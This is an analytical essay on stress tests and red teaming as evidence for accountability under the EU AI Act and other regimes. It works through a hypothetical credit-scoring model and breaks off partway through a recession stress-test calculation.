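# Stress testing and adversarial testing as accountability tools in AI regulation

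## What stress tests and adversarial tests are, and how they serve accountability

A stress test of an artificial intelligence (AI) system checks how the system behaves under conditions harsher than normal use, such as incomplete data, unusual cases or a changed economy. It does not involve an attacker. In an adversarial test, which practitioners also call red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail. Engineers and soldiers developed both methods long before there was AI to regulate, mainly to find weaknesses in their own equipment and plans. Regulators and scholars now also want the tests to provide evidence for holding the makers and users of AI to account.

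A software company might train a credit-scoring model on a lender's past loans and sell it under its own name, which would make the company the provider. A bank that uses the model on its customers would be the deployer. The model estimates each applicant's probability of default from their income, employment, debts and repayment history, and the bank refuses anyone whose estimate exceeds, say, 8 per cent. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, so both companies have legal duties under it.

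### Accuracy tests, stress tests and adversarial tests

The provider will begin with ordinary accuracy testing. It sets aside a random share of the past loans, trains the model on the rest, and compares the model's predictions for the set-aside loans with what those borrowers did. Both shares come from the same pool, so a good result indicates only that the model should do about as well, on average, for future applicants who resemble the past ones.

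D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested production-grade training pipelines for photographs, medical scans, language and health records. They trained the same model repeatedly, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the chance element in training. The resulting models had near-equal accuracy on held-back data but behaved differently under stress tests. If they had all got worse by the same amount, that would have suggested a mismatch between the training data and the world. Their divergence meant that the accuracy check had not determined which of many possible models the pipeline would produce. Two loan models could likewise have identical accuracy scores but treat self-employed applicants quite differently, and the bank could not tell from the scores which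 one it had bought.

For D'Amour and colleagues, a stress test checks a stated expectation about a model on inputs that the tester designs for the purpose. They use three forms:

- A stratified evaluation splits the ordinary test data D′ by some feature A and computes performance separately on each subset D′ₐ, the cases where A = a. The provider might compare error rates for salaried and self-employed applicants.
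- A shifted evaluation draws test cases from a distribution P′ that differs in a chosen way from the training distribution P. Here the provider might use applications from a recession, or blank out a third of the income fields.
- A contrastive evaluation takes single applications, makes altered copies of each, and compares the outputs within each matched set. If only the postcode changes and the score jumps, the provider has something to explain.

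The shifted evaluation comes closest to what engineers mean by stress. Splitting results by group also counts as a stress test, even though it doesn't make the task harder for the model, because an average can hide a failure that affects one group.

In all of these, the tester fixes the conditions beforehand, whereas an adversarial tester pursues a failure and adapts each attempt to the system's last response. Playing a dishonest broker, such a tester might submit the same weak application forty times, rewording the job title and moving debts from one field to another, until the estimate drops below 8 per cent. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, describe the aim as finding failures of very low probability but high severity. They distinguish the method from the laboratory technique of changing an image's pixels imperceptibly to fool a classifier, though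 they think the two can complement each other. The tester does not have to play someone dishonest, since Raji and colleagues also include inputs prompted by a suspicion of unfairness, for instance that a model harms people with a certain combination of characteristics more than either characteristic alone would suggest.

The two methods produce different kinds of evidence. A stress test shows how a system performs under a specific condition, for example that its error rate rose from 6 to 11 per cent when a third of the income fields were blank. In adversarial testing, a successful attack proves that someone can trigger a failure, but gives little idea of how often honest applicants will encounter it. An unsuccessful attack is even harder to interpret, because the result depends on who tried, for how long and with what access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*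 (2026) calls red-teaming a pillar of AI risk assessment but concedes in the same passage that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities.

In practice, the categories overlap. Much red teaming is now automated, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that it overlaps with benchmarking, which compares systems using a standard set of tasks and a common score. Testers also deliberately turn one kind of test into the other. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends that they first search freely for attacks, then rewrite some of the successful ones as repeatable test cases. The broker's trick, once found, would become a fixed test that every later version of the loan model has to pass.

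Benchmark scores are convenient for buyers but often irrelevant to supervisors. *REGATTA* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) in banks, insurers and hospitals, argues that task-success scores do not show whether a set of tests is adequate for a jurisdiction's rules. A test scenario can mention a rule and still fail to catch an agent breaking it.

An audit is broader still. The software standard that Raji and colleagues cite defines it as "an independent evaluation of conformance" to criteria such as regulations, standards and plans. An auditor therefore needs a criterion to measure against, and may spend more time reading documents and talking to staff than examining the model. In the bank's case, test results would be one kind of evidence, but the auditor would also want to know who approved the 8 per cent cut-off and whether the provider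 documented its training data.

### Where the tests come from

Stress testing began with physical things. IEEE's overview *Stress Test* describes how chip makers run devices at raised voltage and temperature for tens to hundreds of hours so that the weak ones fail in the factory. In one production screen, manufacturers apply enough strain to damage defective units but not sound ones. They have to choose the severity of the test, because one that is too gentle or too harsh cannot separate the sound units from the defective ones.

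Software testers adopted the idea and divided it into load testing and stress testing. In the glossary of the testing company imbus, *load testing* covers expected use, from quiet periods to peaks, while *stress testing* covers work at or beyond the specified limits, or with less memory or fewer servers than the system needs. Volume is the lesser concern for a loan model, which may process ten times the usual number of applications promptly and still produce wrong decisions. The strain on predictive models comes from the content of the data. *Meta-learning and Data Augmentation for Stress Testing Forecasting Models* (2024) lists missing values and cases unlike the training data as typical sources.

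Red teaming began in the Cold War. In the early 1960s the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran simulations for the US military in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The red team's task, in the words of *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), was to challenge an institution's assumptions by "thinking like the enemy". Computer security adopted the practice, and companies hired attackers to break into their networks and report back. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) regards AI red teaming as a descendant of this work, but one that often lacks an explicit agreement about what the host and the red team owe each other. In computer security, the host protects good-faith testers from legal action and is open to their reports, and the testers responsibly disclose what they find.

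After the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors put stress tests to public use by requiring banks to show that their capital would survive a severe but plausible downturn. Twenty-five banks failed the 2014 European test. The important change for accountability was that the results went to an authority with power over the bank, rather than just to the company itself, as with a chip maker's test report.

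### Accountability as a relation

Most writers on AI take their account of accountability from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration who was writing about European institutions. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) complained that the word had come to cover transparency, responsiveness and good government in general. He narrowed it to "the obligation to explain and justify conduct" in a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to inform the forum about its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, such as fines, bad publicity, a veto or even a reward. Bovens insists that consequences be possible, even if nobody ever imposes them, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. A provider that posts its test results on a website has been transparent, but it is not yet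 accountable in Bovens's sense if nobody in particular can question it about them.

For the loan model, both the provider and the bank are actors. The forums might include the authority that enforces the AI Act, the banking supervisor, a court and a consumer group. Each forum applies its own criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A test report that reassures the supervisor about losses may therefore be of no use to a court hearing one rejected applicant's case. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party alongside the actor and the forum, with courts often arbitrating disputes over harm.

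Bovens also describes the opposite difficulty, the problem of many hands, which is at least as awkward. The provider trained the model, the bank chose the cut-off, and a credit bureau may have supplied the repayment histories. A test that shows unfair refusals does not show whose decision caused them. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (2026) proposes testing the organisation by tracing who can explain, intervene, override, approve and remediate, and recording where no one is responsible for a problem.

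Tests mainly supply information, the first stage of the accountability relation. They also help with the second stage, because a forum that doubts a result can demand a rerun under other conditions, which is harder to evade than most questions. Tests cannot create the duty to answer, which comes from legislators or contracts, and they cannot impose penalties. A test can measure a four-point gap in error rates between two groups, but someone still has to decide how large a gap is too large.

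Tests also fit Bovens's scheme imperfectly, because the actor in that scheme answers for its conduct, while a test measures how a system behaves. An error rate of 11 per cent describes the system, but the provider answers for when it ran the test, why it chose those conditions, and what it did on seeing the result. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) accordingly recommends that government agencies using AI document the tests they ran, the vulnerabilities they found and the steps they took in response. Keeping such records has side effects. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 100 practitioners, found widespread record-keeping for algorithmic systems, but also tension between internal and external demands and some resistance from employees. Testers may well also change what they write down if they expect a regulator to read it.

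Bovens treats accountability as something that happens after the fact, whereas most of these tests happen before release. But he allows that actors who expect a bad judgement change course early. A test before release can have that effect on the provider, and if the model later does harm, the test also leaves evidence of what the provider knew.

### How testing entered AI accountability

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google at the time, made adversarial testing a set part of an accountability procedure. They proposed an internal audit by a company's own staff before launch, in five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. They argued for using insiders because employees can reach the training data and earlier versions of the model, while outside auditors usually see only its outputs, often after it has already affected people.

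The auditors use a failure mode and effects analysis, a method long used in aerospace and medical devices, to choose what to test. They list the ways a product could foreseeably fail and the consequences of each, then rank the failures by likelihood and severity. For the loan model, a high-ranking failure might be that it treats a missing repayment history as a bad one, so the bank refuses young people and recent immigrants who would have repaid. The auditors could test for this by deleting the histories of reliable borrowers and checking how their scores change. They would then add the result to the analysis, which may change the ranking.

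Raji and colleagues describe audits for two invented clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile, and the auditors could clear it after retraining on more varied faces and some design changes. The other wants a tool to screen for child abuse, where a false alarm may break up a family and a missed case may leave a child dead. That audit might end with the project being cancelled.

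The proposal has weaknesses, some of which Raji and colleagues acknowledge. They estimate the likelihood of a failure from how often it occurs in adversarial testing, but testers look for failures deliberately, so the count partly reflects their effort and skill. They don't specify how close to equal a model's performance must be across groups, saying only that standards similar to the tolerable-risk thresholds of safety engineering could be developed. They also accept that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit. In Bovens's terms, the forum is the company's own management, and an outside authority learns what management chooses or is obliged to pass on.

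*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), guidance for developers that draws on the work of the US standards agency NIST, recommends both red teaming and measuring performance under stress conditions. But people interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) describe red teaming as "the last pass", which begins when development is typically complete and any finding means expensive rework. Organisations that take on regulatory responsibilities often do only the minimum testing that outside authorities require. A rule that specifies a test may therefore limit how much testing gets done.

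Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart (2024) make the most direct claim that the law needs adversarial testing. In *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk*, they conclude that it is "key to enabling compliance with emerging regulation". The AI Act requires providers to evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the researchers find it hard to imagine anyone doing this without systematically trying to misuse the system. Their study was small, based on about five hours of open-ended conversation with five people: three staff of a medical-device maker, a security expert who worked on machine learning in cars, and a policy expert who had worked for the UK's medical-device regulator.

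That is an inference from the wording of the law, and a provider could reply that it can list and analyse misuses on paper. But the security expert found it "quite easy" to push control systems outside their accepted margins of error by poisoning their data or changing their surroundings, which suggests that the designers' analysis on paper had missed something. He is only one witness, though, and when the study quotes the former regulator on testing, he is talking about user trials in the real world.

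The same conversations show how the relation between actor and forum can fail on both sides. The security expert recalled safety engineers who signed off a braking system believing that the vehicle had no machine learning, although all of the system's roughly twenty sensors used it. The device maker's research director said that outside assessors could in principle ask for source code but in practice lack the expertise to check it, and look at the development process instead. The security expert also doubted that testing could measure the risk at all for large connected systems, where one false signal might stop millions of cars within an hour. He said that an engineer ought to have an answer ready for a court, but that he did not know how to arrive at one.

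Getting such an answer for the loan model takes several steps, and a fault in any of them weakens the ones that follow. The first is a legal duty to test, such as the AI Act's requirement that providers test high-risk systems before deployment. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns that requirement into a checklist for hiring tools. Someone then has to choose what to test, such as a recession, blank income fields or a dishonest broker, and someone has to run the test with enough time and access to have a fair chance of finding failures. Whoever scores the results must decide whether a wrongly refused applicant counts the same as a wrongly accepted one. The provider or an evaluator then uses the scores to draw an inference about applicants whom nobody tested. The result reaches an authority only after these steps, and the authority may order a repair, restrict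 the model's use or take no action.

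## What the law requires to be tested

The AI Act requires providers to test high-risk AI systems, such as the loan model, and general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are the most capable models behind chatbots and AI agents. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems but left the wording of the main testing provisions unchanged.

### Testing as part of risk management

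*Article 9* of the AI Act (European Commission online edition) requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them, adopt measures against them, and revise the analysis as data from actual use come in. For the loan model, the risks would include refusing people who would have repaid.

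Paragraph 5 requires that, once the provider has taken its measures, the residual risk from each hazard and from the system as a whole "is judged to be acceptable". The provider must design risks out as far as technically feasible, control those it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It cannot just warn about a fault in the manual if it could have fixed it. The paragraph does not specify who judges the risk or what makes it acceptable. In practice the provider judges first, and an authority may disagree later.

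Under paragraph 6, providers test to find the right measures and to ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. The earlier test with deleted repayment histories would help the provider choose measures if it happened early enough to change the design.

Paragraph 8 requires the provider to test the system before putting it on the market or into service, and at earlier points in development as appropriate. The provider must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. A metric is a quantity to measure, such as the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model refuses, and a threshold is the value that the result must meet.

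The word "probabilistic" could mean only that the threshold is a rate, for example that the model may wrongly refuse at most 7 per cent of good borrowers with incomplete records. It could also mean that the provider has to state how sure it must be of that rate. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 60 out of 1,000 such borrowers in a test, or 6 per cent. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of cases. Here it comes to about 1.5 percentage points, so the true rate could be as high as 7.5 per cent. The model passes if the threshold applies to the observed rate, but fails if it applies to the upper end of the margin. If the provider had tested 4,000 borrowers and found the same rate, the margin would have been about 0.7 points and the model would have passed either way.

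Fixing the threshold in advance stops a provider from running a test and then declaring its score good enough. This is a fairly weak safeguard, because the provider could run informal trials, set a threshold the model would just meet, and then run the official test. Article 9 does not require the provider to file the threshold with anyone beforehand.

The law is unclear about whether providers must address the risks of misuse or only evaluate them. Paragraph 2 requires providers to evaluate risks that may emerge under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and a dishonest broker who rewords applications, as in the earlier example, is easy to foresee. But the same paragraph ties the duty to adopt measures to the risks in its point (a), which concerns use for the intended purpose. Paragraph 5 is broader and covers risks identified and evaluated under the whole of paragraph 2. The broader reading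 makes more sense, since evaluating misuse would achieve little if providers could ignore the result, but a provider's lawyer could argue for the narrower one.

### Robustness and resistance to attack

*Article 15*, also in the European Commission's edition, contains the requirements closest to stress testing and adversarial testing. Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those arising from its interaction with people or other systems. These are problems without an attacker, such as a blank income field or a clerk entering monthly pay as annual pay, and a provider would naturally use stress tests to check for them. Providers may achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans, so the loan system could send incomplete applications to a loan officer instead of scoring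 them.

For systems that continue to learn after sale, paragraph 4 also covers feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape the system's later inputs. If the bank retrains the loan model only on borrowers the model accepted, the new training data will contain no evidence that it wrongly refused anyone. Testing a single version would probably miss this problem, so the provider would have to simulate several rounds of lending and retraining.

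Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to change how a system is used, what it produces or how well it performs. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must address data poisoning, which corrupts the training data; model poisoning, which corrupts a ready-made component used in training; adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err; confidentiality attacks; and flaws in the model. An insider at the credit bureau who marked certain defaulters as reliable, for example, would be committing data poisoning against the loan model.

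The broker is harder to classify. Rewording an application until the score drops alters the output by exploiting a weakness, but the bank has authorised the broker to submit applications. A provider might treat the broker as a user misusing the system, which Article 9 covers, or as an attacker, which Article 15 covers. This choice affects who does the testing, because companies often assign misuse to the product team and attacks to the security team.

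Neither paragraph specifies how resilient a system must be. No system can withstand every attack, so the provider has to decide which attackers to plan for and how much success to tolerate. Under paragraph 2, the Commission must encourage, "as appropriate", the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which leaves how to measure robustness to be settled later.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, repeats a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, the law on the security of products with digital elements. Under this rule, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the provider's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers them. A bank buying such a system should still ask whether the tests behind the declaration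 covered poisoned data and adversarial examples, or only conventional software security.

### Signed test reports

The provider must draw up technical documentation before it sells the system. *Annex IV* (European Commission edition) requires this to include the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, and the metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts. The provider must explain why its performance metrics suit the system and state how accurate the system is for the specific groups it is meant to be used on. The documentation must also include test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons".

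The signature helps with Bovens's problem of many hands because it ties a named person to a test and to what the provider knew on that day. The word "all", taken literally, prevents a provider from filing the favourable run and leaving out the one in which the error rate doubled. However, Annex IV does not define a test report. If three employees spend an afternoon attacking the loan model and describe what they found in a chat channel, the provider may decide that this does not count as a test report.

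The documentation is for national authorities and notified bodies, independent assessors that an authority has designated. A rejected loan applicant has no general right to read it. Under the European Union's amending regulation, small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, may supply the Annex IV information in a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. If the provider of the loan model is a start-up, as it might well be, the supervisor could receive a shorter account of the tests than a large company would have to give.

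### Where the Act names adversarial testing

*Article 55*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Since August 2025, their providers have had to evaluate each model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". The evaluations are meant to identify and mitigate systemic risks, which are specific to the capabilities of the most powerful models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. A model that helped thousands of people break into computer networks would pose such a risk, but one that unfairly refused a single borrower would not.

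Articles 9 and 15 of the EU AI Act do not mention "adversarial testing". Article 9 refers only to testing in general. Article 15 uses the word "adversarial" to describe inputs that the system must withstand, not tests that the provider must run.

Reading the two articles together narrows the difference. Testing under Article 9(6) has to ensure that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include resistance to attack under Article 15(5). The provider of the loan model therefore has to test its resistance to attack, but it could do so by running a fixed set of known attacks, without asking anyone to look for new ones. Crabtree and colleagues hold that evaluating misuse takes adversarial testing. That is sound engineering advice, and an authority might well expect such testing, but the Act does not require it.

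A plausible reason for the difference in wording is that the loan model has an intended purpose, so its provider can specify correct behaviour and measure departures from it. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and its provider cannot list in advance all the harmful uses that people will invent, so someone has to search for them.

Article 55 gives few instructions on how to carry out the testing. It does not set a number of testers or hours, set a pass mark, or require external testers. Until a harmonised standard exists, providers may rely on a code of practice, which covers external testers in more detail, or show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. The recitals (explanatory passages) at the start of the European Union's amending regulation state that codes of practice have limited legal effect and do not give a presumption of conformity.

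The same regulation created another duty that providers would struggle to meet without adversarial testing. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a system with a lawful purpose if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of its design and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. According to the recitals, adequate safeguards must demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, taking into account foreseeable attempts to get round them. The recitals mention red teaming only as a legitimate reason to generate abuse material when checking compliance, where national law provides a defence.

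### When the duties begin

Article 55 already applies, but the high-risk requirements do not. The European Union's amending regulation moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the Act's list of uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. For systems that are regulated products or their safety components, such as those in medical devices, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislators said they delayed the requirements because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. Cooley, a law firm, notes that the schedule did not change for the rules on general-purpose models or for the start of the EU AI Office's enforcement powers.

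Many older systems will be exempt from the requirements for longer. If the provider first sells the loan model in November 2027, it may keep selling the same type and model after the deadline without meeting the requirements, until it changes the design significantly. Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The rule spares providers from redoing finished products, but it also gives them a reason to launch early and delay design changes, perhaps including changes that a stress test has shown to be necessary.

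Some products will be tested under other laws. EU legislators removed machinery from the direct scope of Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act and told the Commission to add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery law by August 2028. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where other product laws already provide equivalent protection, so that providers of those products do not also have to meet certain requirements of the Act.

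### Standards, and who checks the provider's tests

Harmonised standards, written by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to turn phrases such as "as resilient as possible" into procedures that an engineer can follow. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews a published standard against the Act and, if satisfied, submits it for citation in the Official Journal. Once the standard is cited, a provider who follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

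EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI standard to be cited. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard concerns how a provider organises its work, so the loan model's provider could follow it faithfully and still have no agreed figure for how often an attack may succeed.

The standards closer to testing are further behind:

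- On risk management, the standards bodies sent a draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), to their national members for comment in May 2026.
- On cybersecurity, a draft reached the same stage on 7 May, as iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* records.
- On robustness, there is no general standard among the major European projects in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. It does list European work on computer vision and bias, and an international series on the robustness of neural networks.

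In July the data sheet still listed both drafts as under development. A provider can use the international series as guidance, but following it gives no presumption of conformity unless the European bodies adopt it and the Commission cites it.

The standards bodies have tried to catch up by shortening their procedure. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that delayed AI standards could skip the final formal vote if the enquiry, or comment stage, had a positive outcome. The two bodies would then address the comments in the next version of the standard. They described this as exceptional and temporary. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent. Outsiders have good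 reason to ask who proposed a number in a standard and who objected, because that single number may determine how much failure the law tolerates.

Even without a standard, the provider of the loan model must itself check that the system complies, under *Article 43* in the European Commission's edition. Apart from biometrics, providers of stand-alone high-risk systems use internal control, the procedure in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, which involves no outside body. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or, where available, common specifications, which are substitute rules from the Commission. Otherwise, a notified body must examine their quality management system and technical documentation under the European Commission's *Annex VII*. It can also require further tests, or run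 its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it.

Oddly, while standards are missing, a provider of face recognition must bring in an outside assessor, but a provider of credit scoring may approve its own work. The Commission can extend outside assessment to credit scoring and the other listed uses, but it must consider whether enough notified bodies have the capacity to do the work.

Providers of AI in products follow the assessment procedure in the law that covers the product. Some of those laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment if they follow harmonised standards. Under the European Union's amending regulation, a manufacturer may use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A system that is substantially modified needs a new assessment. For systems that continue to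 learn, changes do not count as substantial if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment, so the original tests may have to support claims about versions of the model that do not exist yet.

### What the text leaves open

Standards will not remove all the uncertainty, because some of it comes from the Act's basic terms. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, compared Articles 15 and 55 with machine learning research. The Act does not define robustness. Researchers use the word for resistance to both accidental disturbances and deliberate attacks, but Article 15 puts attacks under cybersecurity. An engineer who reports a "robustness score" may therefore have measured something different from what paragraph 4 requires.

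The requirement that a system perform "consistently" is no clearer. For the loan model, it could mean the same average accuracy from month to month, similar error rates for different groups, or the same answer whenever someone submits the same application. A model can meet any one of these without meeting the others. A provider that tests only the monthly average could report consistent performance while accuracy for self-employed applicants kept falling, as long as accuracy for salaried applicants rose enough to offset it.

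Articles 9 and 15 apply to the whole system, but machine-learning researchers usually test a model by itself. The loan system also includes the application form, the software that fills in missing values and the screen that a loan officer sees. A model that misreads blank fields may do no harm if the form rejects them, and a sound model can fail if the software replaces every missing income with zero. Article 55 instead requires adversarial testing of the model, although most people use a product with filters and tools built around it.

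A provider preparing the documentation would need to match each duty with some form of evidence. For the loan model, the result might look like this:

| Duty | Evidence the provider could produce | What it would still have to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent performance, Article 9(6) | Accuracy by group and by month | Which groups, and how large a gap to allow |
| Foreseeable misuse, Article 9(2) | Adversarial tests with people playing dishonest brokers | The brokers' skill, time and number of attempts |
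| Effects on vulnerable groups, Article 9(9) | Separate results for, say, applicants with disabilities | How to identify them, and how many to include |
| Errors and faults, Article 15(4) | Stress tests with blank or contradictory fields | How many fields to spoil |
| Feedback loops, Article 15(4) | Simulated rounds of lending and retraining | How many rounds, and what the refused borrowers would have done |
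| Data poisoning, Article 15(5) | Retraining on deliberately corrupted records | How many records the attacker controls |

Tests are not always the best evidence. An inspector who reads the access records may find that any employee can alter the repayment histories, which proves the weakness without a staged attack. But to find out how much damage a few hundred false histories could do to the model, the provider would have to retrain it with them and measure the effect.

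The choices in the right-hand column can determine whether a system passes. The loan model might meet its pass mark when a tenth of the income fields are blank but miss it when a third are. Neither Article 9 nor Article 15 specifies which condition the provider should use.

### Fixed numbers in China and disclosure in California

Chinese standards leave companies far fewer choices of this kind. In 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which became the basis for a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, the following year. Providers of chatbots and similar services use these requirements to assess themselves before registering a service with the internet regulator.

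Under the 2024 text, the provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. Assessors draw at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the service should refuse to answer, and the service must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of 300 or more. A model that refused everything would pass that part, so the provider also needs at least 500 questions that the service should answer, and the service may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample of these.

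A supervisor can check such results quickly, and a company that scores 84 per cent cannot argue that it has met the 90 per cent requirement. Luck has little effect. A service that gives acceptable answers 88 per cent of the time would have about a 3 per cent chance of reaching 90 per cent on 1,000 random questions.

An overall rate can still hide a total failure on one risk. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern a particular risk, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A service could get all 25 wrong, answer everything else acceptably, and score 97.5 per cent. The rules fix the number of questions, but the provider compiles its own question bank and so has a good deal of influence over their difficulty. The value of the percentages also depends on the list of risks being tested, which begins with content that violates "core socialist values".

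California's legislators relied on disclosure instead. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework describing the methods and thresholds they use to assess catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of the assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

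SB 53 does not prescribe a particular test or a pass mark. But a company must follow the framework it has published, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Officials and the public can therefore hold the company to its own threshold. This approach is reasonable when nobody yet knows what the right test would be, but it gives companies a reason to commit to very little. It also would not help the bank's loan applicants, because the loan model is far too small to fall under the law and harms people one at a time.

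The EU requires providers of high-risk systems to set a test threshold in advance but lets them choose it. This compromise is defensible in a law that covers credit scoring, exam marking and medical devices, because no single error rate would suit them all. However, it leaves much of the work to supervisors. Before they can establish whether a loan model met its 7 per cent threshold, they may have to argue with the provider about whether 7 per cent was appropriate, and then have a different argument with the next provider.

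A harmonised standard could spare them some of this without setting a universal pass mark. It could specify a minimum number of test cases, require separate results for each affected group, and settle whether a threshold applies to the observed rate or to the upper end of the margin of error. Financial regulators are better placed than engineers on a standards committee to decide how many good borrowers a bank may wrongly refuse. That decision trades some people's access to credit against lenders' losses, and financial regulators already make decisions of that kind.

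## How stress tests are designed and where severity comes from

The AI Act leaves the provider to decide how harsh the test conditions are. That decision matters as much as the pass mark, because almost any system will pass a stress test if the conditions are mild enough and fail if they are harsh enough.

Banks and their supervisors have worked on this problem for longer than AI developers have. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, describe three designs from banking that testers can also apply to AI:

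- A sensitivity test changes one factor and records how the result responds.
- A scenario test changes many factors together, in a combination that could plausibly occur.
- A reverse stress test starts from a failure and looks for the conditions that would cause it.

The provider might run a sensitivity test on the loan model by lowering every applicant's stated income by 5 per cent, then 10, then 15, and counting the refusals at each step. Because nothing else changes, any change in refusals must come from income. If refusals rise slowly at first and then double between 10 and 15 per cent, the model probably depends heavily on some income boundary that the provider should examine.

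A scenario test begins with a description, such as a recession in which unemployment reaches 9 per cent. The tester translates this into values for the model's inputs, assembles a set of applications with those values, and runs the model on them. Choosing the input values takes the most judgement, because the tester cannot work out from an unemployment rate how many applicants will have gaps in their work history, or how many people will stop applying for loans.

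In a reverse stress test, the tester defines a failure, decides which factors may vary, and searches for the smallest change that causes the failure. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, think this design matters most when nobody can list the dangerous scenarios in advance, which they regard as the normal situation for AI agents.

### A recession test of the loan model

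Suppose the provider decides that the model may refuse at most 7 per cent of applicants who would repay (all figures here are illustrative). Most of these applicants have steady incomes, and the model refuses 4 per cent of them. The others lost a job or working hours in the past year, and the model refuses 16 per cent of them because their records look like those of people who default.

If s is the share of good borrowers with interrupted incomes, and e₁ and e₂ are the error rates for steady and interrupted incomes, the overall rate of wrong refusals is:

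E = (1 − s) × e₁ + s × e₂

In an ordinary year s is 10 per cent, so E is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 16, or 5.2 per cent, and the model passes.

The provider runs a sensitivity test by raising s and leaving the error rates alone. Each extra ten percentage points of interrupted incomes adds 1.2 points to E. When s reaches 25 per cent, E is exactly 7 per cent, which is still a pass.

In a real recession, pay would also fall and debts would grow, so the model would make more mistakes in both groups. The provider therefore writes two scenarios:

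| Conditions (illustrative) | Share with interrupted incomes | Wrongly refused, steady incomes | Wrongly refused, interrupted incomes | Wrongly refused overall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 10% | 4% | 16% | 5.2% | Pass |
| Mild recession | 16% | 4.4% | 17.6% | 6.5% | Pass |
| Severe recession | 25% | 5% | 20% | 8.8% | Fail |

The severe recession has the same share of interrupted incomes as the sensitivity test the model passed. If the provider had kept the share at 10 per cent and raised only the error rates to their severe levels, E would have been 6.5 per cent and the model would have passed again. The model therefore passes with either change alone but fails with both. The combined effect is slightly larger than the sum of the two separate effects because the group that grows is also the one whose error rate rises most.

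To find the breaking point, the provider can scale all the changes together. Let t be 0 in an ordinary year and 1 in the severe recession, which puts the mild recession at 0.4. With these figures:

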